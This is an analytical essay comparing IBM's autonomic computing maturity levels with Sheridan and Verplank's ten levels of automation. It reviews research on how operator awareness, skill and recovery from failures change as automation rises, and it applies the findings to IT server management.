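Companies can make their servers more alike so that one package suits more of them. But a faulty package then damages more servers, and departments may resist giving up the machines they prefer. Policies also take work to prepare. According to Musich, the United States Tennis Association needed five full-time people for two months to automate the movement of computing capacity with IBM's tools. That is about 1,600 hours of work.

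This argument is a reason not to treat the maturity levels as a ladder that every company should climb. Level 1 may be right for a task that staff will perform on six servers and never again. Brown and Hellerstein also thought that administrators would adopt automation only if they understood how it worked and had a history of success with it. A failure rate of nearly one in five would make that history hard to build.

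### After the forecast dates

By 2009, the dates by which Ganek expected broad coverage at the adaptive level had passed. Calinescu was a computer scientist at Oxford who had worked on a commercial system for managing data centres. In *Reconfigurable Service-Oriented Architecture for Autonomic Computing*, published that year, he acknowledged successes with specific management tasks but wrote that even the latest systems had "only limited and isolated elements of autonomic functionality", almost a decade after the idea's launch. His description resembles Telford's from five years earlier, which suggests that coverage had grown much less than Ganek expected.

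Calinescu gave three reasons:

- **Interfaces.** Makers of hardware and software gave their products different management interfaces, so an autonomic manager could not read and adjust them all in the same way.
- **Fixed knowledge.** Developers wrote the details of particular resources into the manager's own code. A manager built for web servers could handle web servers well, but extending it to a new kind of storage cost too much.
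- **Scale.** Low-skilled operators can run a small, simple system cheaply. Customers therefore needed autonomic managers mainly for large and complex systems, where they are hardest to build.

The first two reasons help explain why closed loops appeared one product at a time, and why Whirlpool had to wait for SAP. Calinescu based his assessment on experience rather than a count of installed systems, and he was introducing a framework meant to solve these problems.

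*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about practice. Between November 2020 and July 2022, the researchers invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries to complete a questionnaire, and 184 did. Of these, 100 had worked with a self-adaptive system, the survey's term for one with a control loop. Most of the 100 were engineers, and 76 had at least nine years in the profession.

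Automatic scaling, as in the online shop, was the most common kind of adaptation they described, with 33 mentions. By 2022 engineers could get it ready-made from cloud providers such as Amazon or from Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications across many machines. Automatic tuning of settings had 28 mentions. Another 22 descriptions covered only monitoring and analysis. One of these was of a system that monitored servers' memory, processors and disks and suggested fixes for people to carry out.

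Weyns and colleagues also asked how automated most of each respondent's self-adaptive systems were:

| Degree of automation | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A mixture of semi-automated and fully automated | 47 |
| Semi-automated | 31 |
| Fully automated | 19 |
| Other | 3 |

Two of the three "other" answers reported no automation, and the third was "fully-automated till first incident". Two thirds of the respondents worked with at least some fully automated adaptation, but fewer than one in five described it as the norm. The questionnaire did not define "semi-automated", which could cover both operators who approve every change and those who make changes by hand, so the answers cannot be converted into IBM's levels.

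People also helped make the automation trustworthy. When Weyns and colleagues asked practitioners how they ensured they could trust their systems, extensive testing came up in 58 answers, monitoring and alerts during operation in 27, and human supervision in 22. Some respondents treated supervision as temporary. One wrote of "human supervision until confident", and another of relaxing it gradually after a system went live. The risks that respondents reported were a reason to keep it. Just over half of the 100 said they had met risks at least sometimes when building such systems, and one had seen a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, cause a worse outage than the original fault.

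The sample probably overstates how common self-adaptation is. Weyns and colleagues, several of whom specialise in the subject, recruited through their own contacts in industry, although they tried to invite engineers from many fields. The survey also covers systems well outside IT departments, such as factory equipment, vehicles and a robot that adjusts how much it feeds mink according to what they left last time. The proportion of fully automated systems in company data centres could therefore be higher or lower than 19 per cent.

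The respondents had made the least progress with business goals, which define IBM's level 5. Of the 100, 78 used self-adaptation to improve performance and 61 to automate tasks, but only 15 used it to deal with changes in business goals. Weyns and colleagues suggested that engineers may find it hard to translate such goals into technical measurements, or that industry has not yet tried self-adaptation on changes that large. They thought the second explanation was more likely but called for further study.

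## Sheridan's ten levels compared with IBM's five

The ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for underwater robots in 1978 separates operators who must approve each change from operators who can only veto it. IBM's five maturity levels do not make this distinction.

### From undersea robots to ten levels

The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to know how people could best use such machines to search under water, recover objects and handle equipment. Many undersea jobs vary too much for a machine that repeats a fixed sequence, and nobody at the time knew how to build a robot that could do them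 alone.

The two engineers therefore looked at arrangements in between, especially supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine a task, watches it work and steps in when necessary. In one system under development at the laboratory, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator chose the task and the force limit, left the repetition to the computer, and could take over at once by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

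Sheridan restated the scale 22 years later with two psychologists, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases their ten levels. Its last column shows what happens at each level if the operator is busy, asleep or away from the screen.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
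| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone | Nothing changes |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Nothing changes |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing changes |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing changes |
| 5 | Suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing changes |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | The change goes ahead |
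| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | The change has happened, and a report is waiting |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | The change has happened, and the operator does not hear of it |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | The change has happened, and the operator may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The change has happened, and the operator has no part in it |

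Up to level 4, the operator makes the whole decision and carries it out. The computer affects only how many options the operator considers. The single suggestion at level 4 is a bigger step than it looks, because an operator with a full list has to compare remedies, while one with a single recommendation can accept it without thinking of the others. Even a shortlist can influence the decision. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an article on teamwork between people and machines, doubted that a machine that filters the options has less autonomy than one that selects an action. If the operator has no other way to find out what the options were, the filter may determine the choice.

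At level 5, the computer carries out the action only if the operator approves it. Levels 2 to 5 are therefore all advisory automation. Closed-loop automation begins at level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator objects.

In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer announced its choice in plenty of time for the operator to stop it, whereas the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. The original table also divided each level into functions such as getting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the table included no function for stopping an action, although level 6 depends on it.

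From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out. At level 7 the computer must report the change, which gives the operator a chance to check and reverse it. At level 8 it reports only when asked, so the operator must already suspect something. Levels 8 and 9 are hard to tell apart in an IT department, because management software usually keeps a log that operators can search, and people normally write the rules for which changes trigger an alert.

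### Four stages and four levels

The title of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers dropped this limit and applied the levels to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked, in a comment quoted by Johnson and colleagues, that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected.

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work involved in a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each stage separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each stage.

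The stages correspond closely to the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of IBM's control loop. The third stage matches least closely. An autonomic manager can finish a plan and still have to wait for someone to accept it, so König added a separate step for deciding. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the decision and the selection of an action as one function. An older IBM diagram, which Ganek and Corbi reprinted, has a loop of only three steps: measure, decide and control. It has no separate step for analysis.

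A single number is not enough to describe a program's autonomy. One hypothetical program collects data from every machine and traces a fault to its cause, but leaves the remedy to the operator. Another waits for the operator to find the cause and type it in, then works out a remedy and applies it. Each program automates two of the four stages, so an average would give them the same score, even though the first needs an operator who can choose and carry out repairs and the second needs one who can diagnose faults.

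IBM's customers could automate some stages more than others. According to Enterprise Management Associates, IBM sold Tivoli Monitoring for monitoring, Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator for analysis, and Tivoli Provisioning Manager for planning and execution. A customer who bought only Tivoli Monitoring would have automated the first stage and left the other three to staff.

The wording of the ten levels fits the third stage best. A time limit for a veto makes sense when software is about to change a server's settings, but not when it is reading the server's temperature. For the other three stages, a rough grade such as low or high avoids the false precision of a number from 1 to 10.

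Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing the level of automation for each stage mainly by how it affects human performance. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions could be. A company that follows this advice might automate nearly all its data gathering and let software resize caches, but require a person to approve deleting customer records.

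### Placing IBM's levels on the four stages

Both scales have a level 4, but at Sheridan's the computer only suggests an action, while at IBM's it takes one. Referring to IBM's levels by name avoids confusing the two. In the table below, the numbers in the third stage are Sheridan's, and a question mark indicates a doubtful placement.

| IBM level | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
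|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Low | None | 1 | By hand |
| Managed | High | Low (?) | 1, perhaps 2 (?) | Mostly by hand (?) |
| Predictive | High | High | 4 or 5 (?) | By hand at 4, automatic at 5 |
| Adaptive | High | High | About 7 (?) | Automatic |
| Autonomic | High | High | 7, 8 or 9 (?) | Automatic |

**Basic** is the easiest level to place. Some data gathering is automatic even here, because each component produces its own data, such as a server's log, but staff do everything else.

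At **Managed**, software collects data from many machines onto a few consoles, which justifies a high grade for the first stage. How much the operator can see still depends on what the applications record. Ganek and Corbi described a proposed standard, Application Response Measurement, in which programmers add calls to an application so that monitoring software can track its response times and failures. Without calls like these, a console might show normal processor and memory figures while customers' transactions have stopped.

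The other three grades for Managed are less certain. Ganek and Corbi wrote that the consoles shorten the time administrators need to collect and synthesise information, so the software must do a little of the analysis. Staff choose the action, which is level 1, but if the problem-tracking system lists remedies that worked before, the choice is closer to level 2. IBM's tools for the Managed level also include automated software installation, where an administrator decides what to install and a program installs it.

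At IBM's **Predictive** level, staff approve and initiate the actions that the system recommends. The 1978 table treats approving an action and starting it as separate functions, and at its level 5 the person approves the action and the computer starts it. Read literally, Predictive is therefore level 4, because staff do both. But "initiates" could also mean pressing a button, after which software does the rest, and that would be level 5. IBM did not specify which it meant, and customers' products could have worked either way.

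More than one person may also have to approve a recommendation, as IBM's promise of a "shorter approval cycle" at the Predictive level suggests. Sheridan's levels divide a decision between one person and one computer, so a recommendation that waits two days for a manager and one that an operator accepts in ten seconds both count as level 5.

**Adaptive** belongs near level 7 if staff receive a report of each change, as they do in Ganek and Corbi's story of the freezing server. However, IBM's definition does not require a report. Under that definition, staff manage performance against SLAs, and if they did so by watching response times and opening the change log only when a target was missed, the system would be at level 8. A company could also give its staff a short time to object to each change, and IBM would probably still have called the system Adaptive.

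IBM expected companies to move from Predictive to Adaptive as technology improved and trust grew. On Sheridan's scale, moving from level 5 to level 7 can require only a change in permission. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to work without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A program that diagnoses a fault, chooses a remedy and applies it once approved is already self-sufficient for that job. Its owner can move it to level 7 by removing the need for approval.

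**Autonomic** is the hardest of IBM's levels to place on Sheridan's scale. Ganek and Corbi wrote that people would use a fully autonomic system to monitor business processes or change its objectives. Operators who watch sales and delivery times are unlikely to read a report on every change to a cache, so individual changes would probably happen at level 8 or 9. Level 7 is also possible, because IBM's definition does not rule out such reports. Level 10 fits badly because staff can still change the system's goals. Sheridan's levels do not cover the setting of policy, although policy is the main difference between Autonomic and Adaptive.

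### One frozen server, level by level

To follow the same fault through both scales, suppose Ganek and Corbi's freezing server has 16 gigabytes of memory, with 14 in use. Its caches, which hold frequently used data, take up 1 of those 14 gigabytes and are too small. Doubling the caches to 2 gigabytes would cure the freezes. Restarting the server every night would make the freezes less frequent, and a second server would take half the load. These figures and remedies are hypothetical.

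| Sheridan's level | What the operator sees | What the operator decides | What the operator does | Nearest IBM level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaints and raw logs, or one console with data from all the machines | What is wrong and how to fix it | Changes the cache setting by hand | Basic with separate logs, Managed with one console |
| 2 | Every remedy the software knows, including a second server | Which remedy suits the fault | Carries it out | Managed, if its tools list remedies |
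| 3 | Two remedies: larger caches or a nightly restart | Which of the two to use, if either | Carries it out | Between Managed and Predictive |
| 4 | One recommendation: raise the caches to 2 gigabytes | Whether the advice is right and the moment suitable | Changes the setting by hand | Predictive, if staff execute |
| 5 | The same recommendation, with a button to approve it | The same as at level 4 | Presses the button or rejects the advice | Predictive, if software executes |
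| 6 | A notice that the caches will grow in five minutes | Whether to stop the change | Vetoes it or lets the time run out | None |
| 7 | A report with the old and new settings | Whether to keep the change | Checks that the freezes have stopped, or rolls the change back | Adaptive |
| 8 | A working service, with the change in a log | Whether anything is odd enough to look up | Searches the log if so | Adaptive without reports, or Autonomic |
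| 9 | A report only if the software rates the change as important | How to respond if a report arrives | Usually nothing | Possibly Autonomic |
| 10 | Nothing about the change | Nothing about the change | Nothing | None |

At levels 4 and 5 the operator faces the same question, but the risks differ. An operator who changes the setting by hand might type 20 gigabytes instead of 2, a slip that software would not make. But an operator who has to log on to the server might notice that another program has just taken the spare memory, while one who only presses a button has less reason to look.

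Either way, the recommendation needs to contain more than an instruction. According to Johnson and colleagues, a person who approves an action depends on the computer to provide the action, the reasoning behind it, and a level of confidence. For the caches, useful reasoning would be that they filled up before each of the last nine freezes and that 2 gigabytes of memory are still free. An operator can check both within a minute.

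The step from 5 to 6 depends heavily on timing. Let T be the time until the next freeze, R the time the operator takes to respond, and V the time the software allows for a veto. If the change itself takes no time, approval at level 5 prevents the freeze only when

R < T.

At level 6 the software prevents the freeze when V < T, even if nobody is watching. But the operator can stop a mistaken change only when R < V. For the veto to be real and the repair still to come in time, both conditions must hold:

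R < V < T.

Suppose the software predicts a freeze in six minutes and, at level 6, allows five minutes for a veto. Both levels work during the day, when an operator responds in two minutes. At level 5 the approval comes four minutes before the freeze, and at level 6 the operator has three minutes left to veto. At night, the operator on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log on and read the message. At level 5 the server freezes nine minutes before the approval arrives. At level 6 the software enlarges the caches in time, but before the operator can object.

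No choice of V solves the problem at night, because a useful veto period would have to last more than 15 minutes and the freeze comes after six. A system that runs at level 6 by day can therefore work much like level 7 after midnight, without any change to its settings. This is probably acceptable for caches, since an operator can reset them in the morning and each freeze is expensive, but it would be a poor arrangement for a change that nobody can undo.

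The difference between levels 7 and 10 may appear only weeks later. After the change, the server uses 15 gigabytes of memory. A month later, the company installs a reporting program that needs 2 gigabytes, and the server runs out. The program would just have fitted before the change. An operator who received a report at level 7 may connect the two events. At level 8, the operator has to think of searching the log for a change to the caches. At level 9, the software may have rated such a small change as unimportant and not reported it. At level 10, the operator has no part in the decision and has to reconstruct what happened from the state of the machine.

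Under IBM's Autonomic level, a policy might give customers' transactions priority over internal reports. The software could then keep the larger caches and delay the reporting program. The operator would see late reports and healthy sales, and have to ask the finance department whether that priority still holds on the last day of the quarter. The software may have changed the caches at Sheridan's level 7 or 8, as it could under IBM's Adaptive level, but Sheridan's scale doesn't cover the operator's conversation with the finance department.

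### Where IBM's scale falls short

IBM's scale has no level between staff approving every action and the system acting by itself. It leaves out the veto, where the system acts unless staff stop it. Companies could use this arrangement as a trial to learn how the software behaves when it acts. For example, a company that expects to let software resize caches alone can first have it announce each change, give operators time to stop it during the day, and look closely at every case in which they do.

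IBM's scale also grades an organisation and its technology together. Enterprise Management Associates explained how a company could assess itself separately on processes, tools, skills and benchmarks. A company that deals with each fault informally as it comes up is at Basic for processes. To reach Managed, it must document its procedures and start adopting published good practice, such as the Information Technology Infrastructure Library.

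A company may therefore get four different answers. Suppose it installs software that resizes caches without approval, but its staff have never written down how they handle a frozen server. For this fault, its tools are Adaptive and its processes are Basic. An overall rating of Managed or Predictive would describe neither, and an operator could not tell from it whether the software needs approval.

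Still, IBM had a reason for including the organisation. The way a company trains and measures its staff affects how they use their authority. An operator at Sheridan's level 5 whose manager counts closed tickets has an incentive to approve quickly, and the ten levels don't cover such incentives.

### Work outside Sheridan's single step

Sheridan's scale does not account for the scope of the task, so almost any machine can be called fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The cache software is at level 7 for setting a cache size but at level 1 for keeping the online shop profitable, to which it contributes no decisions. Johnson and colleagues made the same point with the driverless cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge competition. Some of the cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only partly autonomous at finishing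 the course.

Scope also determines how much work a level creates. If a company has 400 application servers and each needs a cache change once every five working days, there are 80 changes a day. At level 5, approving them at three minutes each takes four hours, and an operator may start approving changes without checking them. At level 7, the same operator has 80 reports to read each day and may well stop reading them, which would make the arrangement hard to distinguish from level 8.

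Repeated decisions can also cause problems that no single step reveals. Huebscher and McCann warned of "state-flapping", in which a self-managing system swings back and forth between states or policies. The application server might have one rule that enlarges its caches when a freeze is likely and another that shrinks them when free memory runs low. The software could change the setting every few minutes all night. Each change follows a sensible rule and is reported accurately, so level 7 describes every step correctly, but the operator's main task in the morning is to find the conflict between the rules.

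The levels also do not show who wrote the policy or how much of the decision it settled in advance. An operator may have written a rule that sets the caches to 2 gigabytes whenever a freeze is likely. A person has then already chosen the remedy, and the software only detects when to apply it. If the policy instead requires every transaction to finish within two seconds, the software has to choose the remedy as well. Both systems can run at level 7, but the second can surprise its operators much more.

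People do not write every policy directly. Huebscher and McCann described research in which software derives rules by profiling how administrators respond to problems or by tracking changes in a system's logs. If an operator once doubled a cache as a stopgap before a holiday, the software could later do the same on every server. Someone would have to review the derived rules to catch this, and neither the ten levels nor the four stages include that review.

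The automation needs maintenance too. The records of past problems that the software uses to predict a freeze go out of date. If a new version of the application server measures its caches by number of items instead of gigabytes, an operator has to correct the records and the rules before the software can safely act again. Brown and Hellerstein found the same kind of work in automated installation.

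Moving a system from level 5 to level 7 can therefore spare its operators 80 approvals a day, but add a monthly review of the rules and a round of tests after every upgrade. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that automation replaces some of people's work, but also changes what they do and can require new coordination from them. Sheridan and Verplank had similarly expected in 1978 that as computers took over some functions from the operators of undersea vehicles, the demands on the operators' other functions would grow.

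## What experiments show about operators as automation rises

### The hardest cases with the least practice

Much of the research on how automation affects operators goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that both duties need abilities that people acquire and keep by running the plant themselves.

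As automation rises, operators first lose practice. Suppose five operators of the online shop handle 200 faults a year, or 40 each, and software then takes over 95 per cent of them. Each operator is left with two faults a year, and these are the ones the software could not handle. Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

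An operator running a plant has a mental picture of what it is doing and will probably do next. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up that picture. An IT operator called at three in the morning has to start work without one.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for operators, even though it looks easier than taking over. Experiments on vigilance had shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to notice when they stop working. Companies usually install automation because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results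 look acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a program slowly uses up memory on the shop's web servers, an autonomic manager may keep response times steady for days by adding servers. The service looks healthy to the operator until the manager can add no more, and by then every server is short of memory.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to automation that only gives advice. She wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

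Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She concluded that the most successful systems, which need people least often, may need the largest investment in training operators. She based much of this on what psychologists knew about skill and attention, and gave few measurements of her own. She did not test how the harm changes as a system takes over more of the work.

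### When the automation fails

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants worked on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had to manage when it failed. A chart that the American research organisation MITRE reproduced from their article shows five conditions, from manual work through decision support, "consensual" AI (which needs the person's consent) and "monitored" AI (which the person can veto) to full automation.

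Full automation gave the worst result. Participants who had lost situation awareness, the grasp of what a system is doing and what is likely to happen next, also took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this awareness probably declined because participants went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. Their result supports Bainbridge's point about the missing mental picture, but a laboratory session is too short to test her claim that skills fade over months or years.

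Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a less consistent pattern than the one reported four years earlier. Conditions in their task kept changing, and the automation failed several times. Operators' recovery from these failures did not get steadily worse as automation rose, and their situation awareness improved on the whole.

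In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues found that more automation improves routine work and reduces workload, but performance suffers more when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summed up this result with the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020).

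The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared rankings instead of raw results. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation. A condition ranked higher if it automated a later stage of the work, or did more within a stage. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With no ties in the degree of automation,

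τ = (C − D) / √(N × U),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, U the number whose results differ, C the number of pairs in which more automation went with a higher result, and D the number in which it went with a lower one. Suppose manual work comes first out of five conditions, full automation comes last, and the three in between tie. Seven of the ten pairs then differ, all in the same direction, and τ = −7/√(10 × 7), or −0.84. That is the score the meta-analysis gave Endsley and Kiris's experiment for performance after the failure.

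| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages show the direction and consistency of the effects, but not their size. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether the automated group took two extra seconds or two extra minutes to recover, as long as the difference is significant. A small experiment that misses a real difference scores 0.

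Harm seemed to become likely when automation moved past the stage of analysing information, among the four stages, to that of choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers' explanation was that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of the situation, and so can carry on when the software stops. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90, the most striking figure in the meta-analysis, is one of the least secure.

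On IBM's scale, a company crosses this boundary when it moves from Managed to Predictive and the software starts to recommend remedies. The operator has already stopped working out remedies by the time the company moves from Predictive to Adaptive, when the software begins to act on its own recommendations. This later step raises the degree of automation further, and IBM's customers might have expected it to be the dangerous one.

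IBM expected staff at the Predictive level to grow comfortable with the system's advice. If the meta-analysis is right, they may also lose some of their ability to tell when the advice is wrong. A company could automate only the diagnosis, with software that traces the freezing server to its small caches and leaves the operator to decide what to do about them.

### Licensed crews in a control room

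Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone else, and the trade-off largely disappeared when they looked at those four alone.

| Who took part | Effect of more automation on routine work | Effect after a failure | Effect on awareness |
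|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a drone task outside their expertise | Worse | Not measured | None found |
| Military personnel, in futuristic scenarios | None found | Not measured | None found |
| Air traffic controllers | None found | None found | None found |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not measured | Not measured |

Jamieson and Skraaning took this to suggest that the trade-off might hold only for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. The table is weak evidence for that, because only one row has any result for failures, and the first experiment had so few participants (six) that it could have missed quite a large effect.

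In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies in nuclear control-room simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Specialists searched the data for moments when a crew was out of the loop, meaning that it had lost track of the plant. They classified 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it, then examined those 17 closely. They did not find the decline in performance that the researchers had expected.

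Two studies from 2002 tested software that helps crews carry out written procedures. In the first, most participants were engineers working alone. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance in a failure. The second study, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) discuss in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used licensed crews and four degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts, while workload and performance in a failure did not change.

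Such crews might cope better than students because they know the plant from years of training and work, and the software is only a small part of that knowledge. They also rehearse failures and work in teams, where one member may notice what another has missed. Crews who already understand a plant may also use the attention that automation frees to watch the rest of it, which would explain the rise in awareness.

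Wickens and colleagues did not accept the experiment as a fair test. Their most serious objection is that a valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the procedure software kept working. The tree-felling saying is about automation that breaks, so it has little to do with automation that keeps helping while something else breaks. In that case, more automation might well be useful. The two sides may also disagree about what the experiment measured, since Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article listed its task performance under routine work and their 2020 article treated it as performance in a failure.

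The awareness result also has a problem, because it rests on crews' ratings of how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues replied that a person can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. General knowledge of the plant would therefore be enough to score well.

Only eight crews took part. A simple test would count the crews that did worse with the highest degree of automation than with manual work. Even if seven of the eight did worse, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would have a 7 per cent probability (18/256) of arising by chance, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers' own test also used the size of the differences and was more sensitive, but an experiment with eight crews can still fail to detect a harm that matters in a nuclear plant.

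The crews' own reports fit the trade-off more closely. As automation increased, they rated their cooperation with it lower and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties. Both results were statistically clearer than the one for awareness, which only just reached significance, but the effect on out-of-the-loop difficulties was smaller than the effect on awareness. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Experienced operators can sense that an arrangement would fail them in difficult conditions even if it does not in the simulator, although a dislike of new software could produce the same answers.

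In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five of their critics' objections and maintained that nobody had shown the trade-off in complex work. Other studies of realistic work have had mixed results. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants gave good performance and lowered workload but reduced operators' awareness. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert operators on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. These findings don't support the simple view that automation causes problems only for students and not for professionals.

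How much operators can see of the automation may matter as much as who they are. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), displays that showed what the automation was doing helped operators when it controlled individual components, but no benefit appeared when it took over whole steps of a procedure. An IT company therefore cannot assume that a good log of changes will make up for handing work over to automation.

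### Are levels any use?

By 2018 researchers were disputing the levels themselves as well as the trade-off. In a critique published that year, David Kaber, who had worked on the levels with Endsley, accepted that the experiments gave inconsistent results and that models of how people process information might not describe what operators do in complex systems, but he wanted to repair the levels rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) called for descriptions of how people actually respond at each level, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks for designers.

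Kaber's best argument for keeping levels is that engineers have to decide now how much to automate, levels are easy to use, and nobody has a proven replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended levels on similar practical grounds, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about design. The meta-analysis gives designers a rule they can apply, which is that people who must be able to recover from a failure should stay involved in choosing what to do.

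Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the lack of a replacement did not justify keeping a model that predicts badly, because such a model can mislead a designer who would have done better without it. They also saw no reason to think that finer levels would predict better than coarse ones. Their reanalysis of a 1998 simulator study had shaken their confidence in the basic idea of levels of automation. Specialists had classed six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classes by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices were active. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification.

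Some people who tried to use levels of automation at work also had difficulty with them. Several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy, then revised them after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, and the many possible combinations don't form a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. IBM had met much the same difficulty when it replaced its single scale with three axes.

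Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues objected to levels of autonomy because a scale records how a person and a machine divide a job, but the two usually depend on each other while they do it. For example, an operator who approves a change needs the software's evidence, and the software may need to be told that a sale starts at noon. They argued that a designer should begin with what each needs from the other, and that the division of work will follow. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a similar position in 2012 and told the armed forces to stop using levels of autonomy. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the people in charge.

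Levels of autonomy are least useful for predicting performance. "Level 5", for example, is a poor guide to how quickly an operator will recover from a failure, because training, displays and the kind of failure also matter. Levels are more useful for describing what the software is permitted to do. A database change may wait for approval or go ahead after five minutes, depending on how somebody configured the software, and an operator needs to know which.

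### From control rooms to server rooms

Neither the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis nor the nuclear studies tested IT operators. Any conclusions they support about running databases and web servers are inferred from people who fly, direct air traffic or run plants, and some of these inferences are safer than others.

Bainbridge's point about practice probably applies to IT as well, because diagnosing faults in any large system takes skill. Her point about the operator's picture of the current state may apply even more strongly, since an on-call IT operator may be asleep, while a control-room crew is at least sitting in front of the plant. Her point about the fine timing of manual control matters less, because server operators type commands rather than steer. Unlike a pilot, an IT operator who does not understand what the software did can often roll back to the previous day's settings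 first and look for the cause afterwards, provided the change can be undone.

The nuclear results are harder to apply to IT. Licensed crews train for failures and follow written procedures that cover many of them. Many IT departments have neither the training nor the procedures, and a company at IBM's Basic level gives its operators less support than Jamieson and Skraaning's crews had. Those operators may be experts, but like the students, they face a failure of the automation without having rehearsed for it.

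Discussion of the newest systems still rests largely on argument. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Her doubts about monitoring fit this arrangement almost word for word, but the post reports no experiment. One difference from the automation she knew is that language-model agents can explain a proposed change in ordinary sentences. This may help an operator check the change, or it may just make the operator more likely to believe the explanation.

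IT departments are unusually well placed to get better evidence, because a company can often copy part of its own system onto spare machines, whereas a nuclear simulator is large and expensive. The company could have one group of operators work for three months with software that only diagnoses faults, and another with software that also recommends the repair. It could then switch the software off without warning, break something, and time how long each group takes to restore the service.

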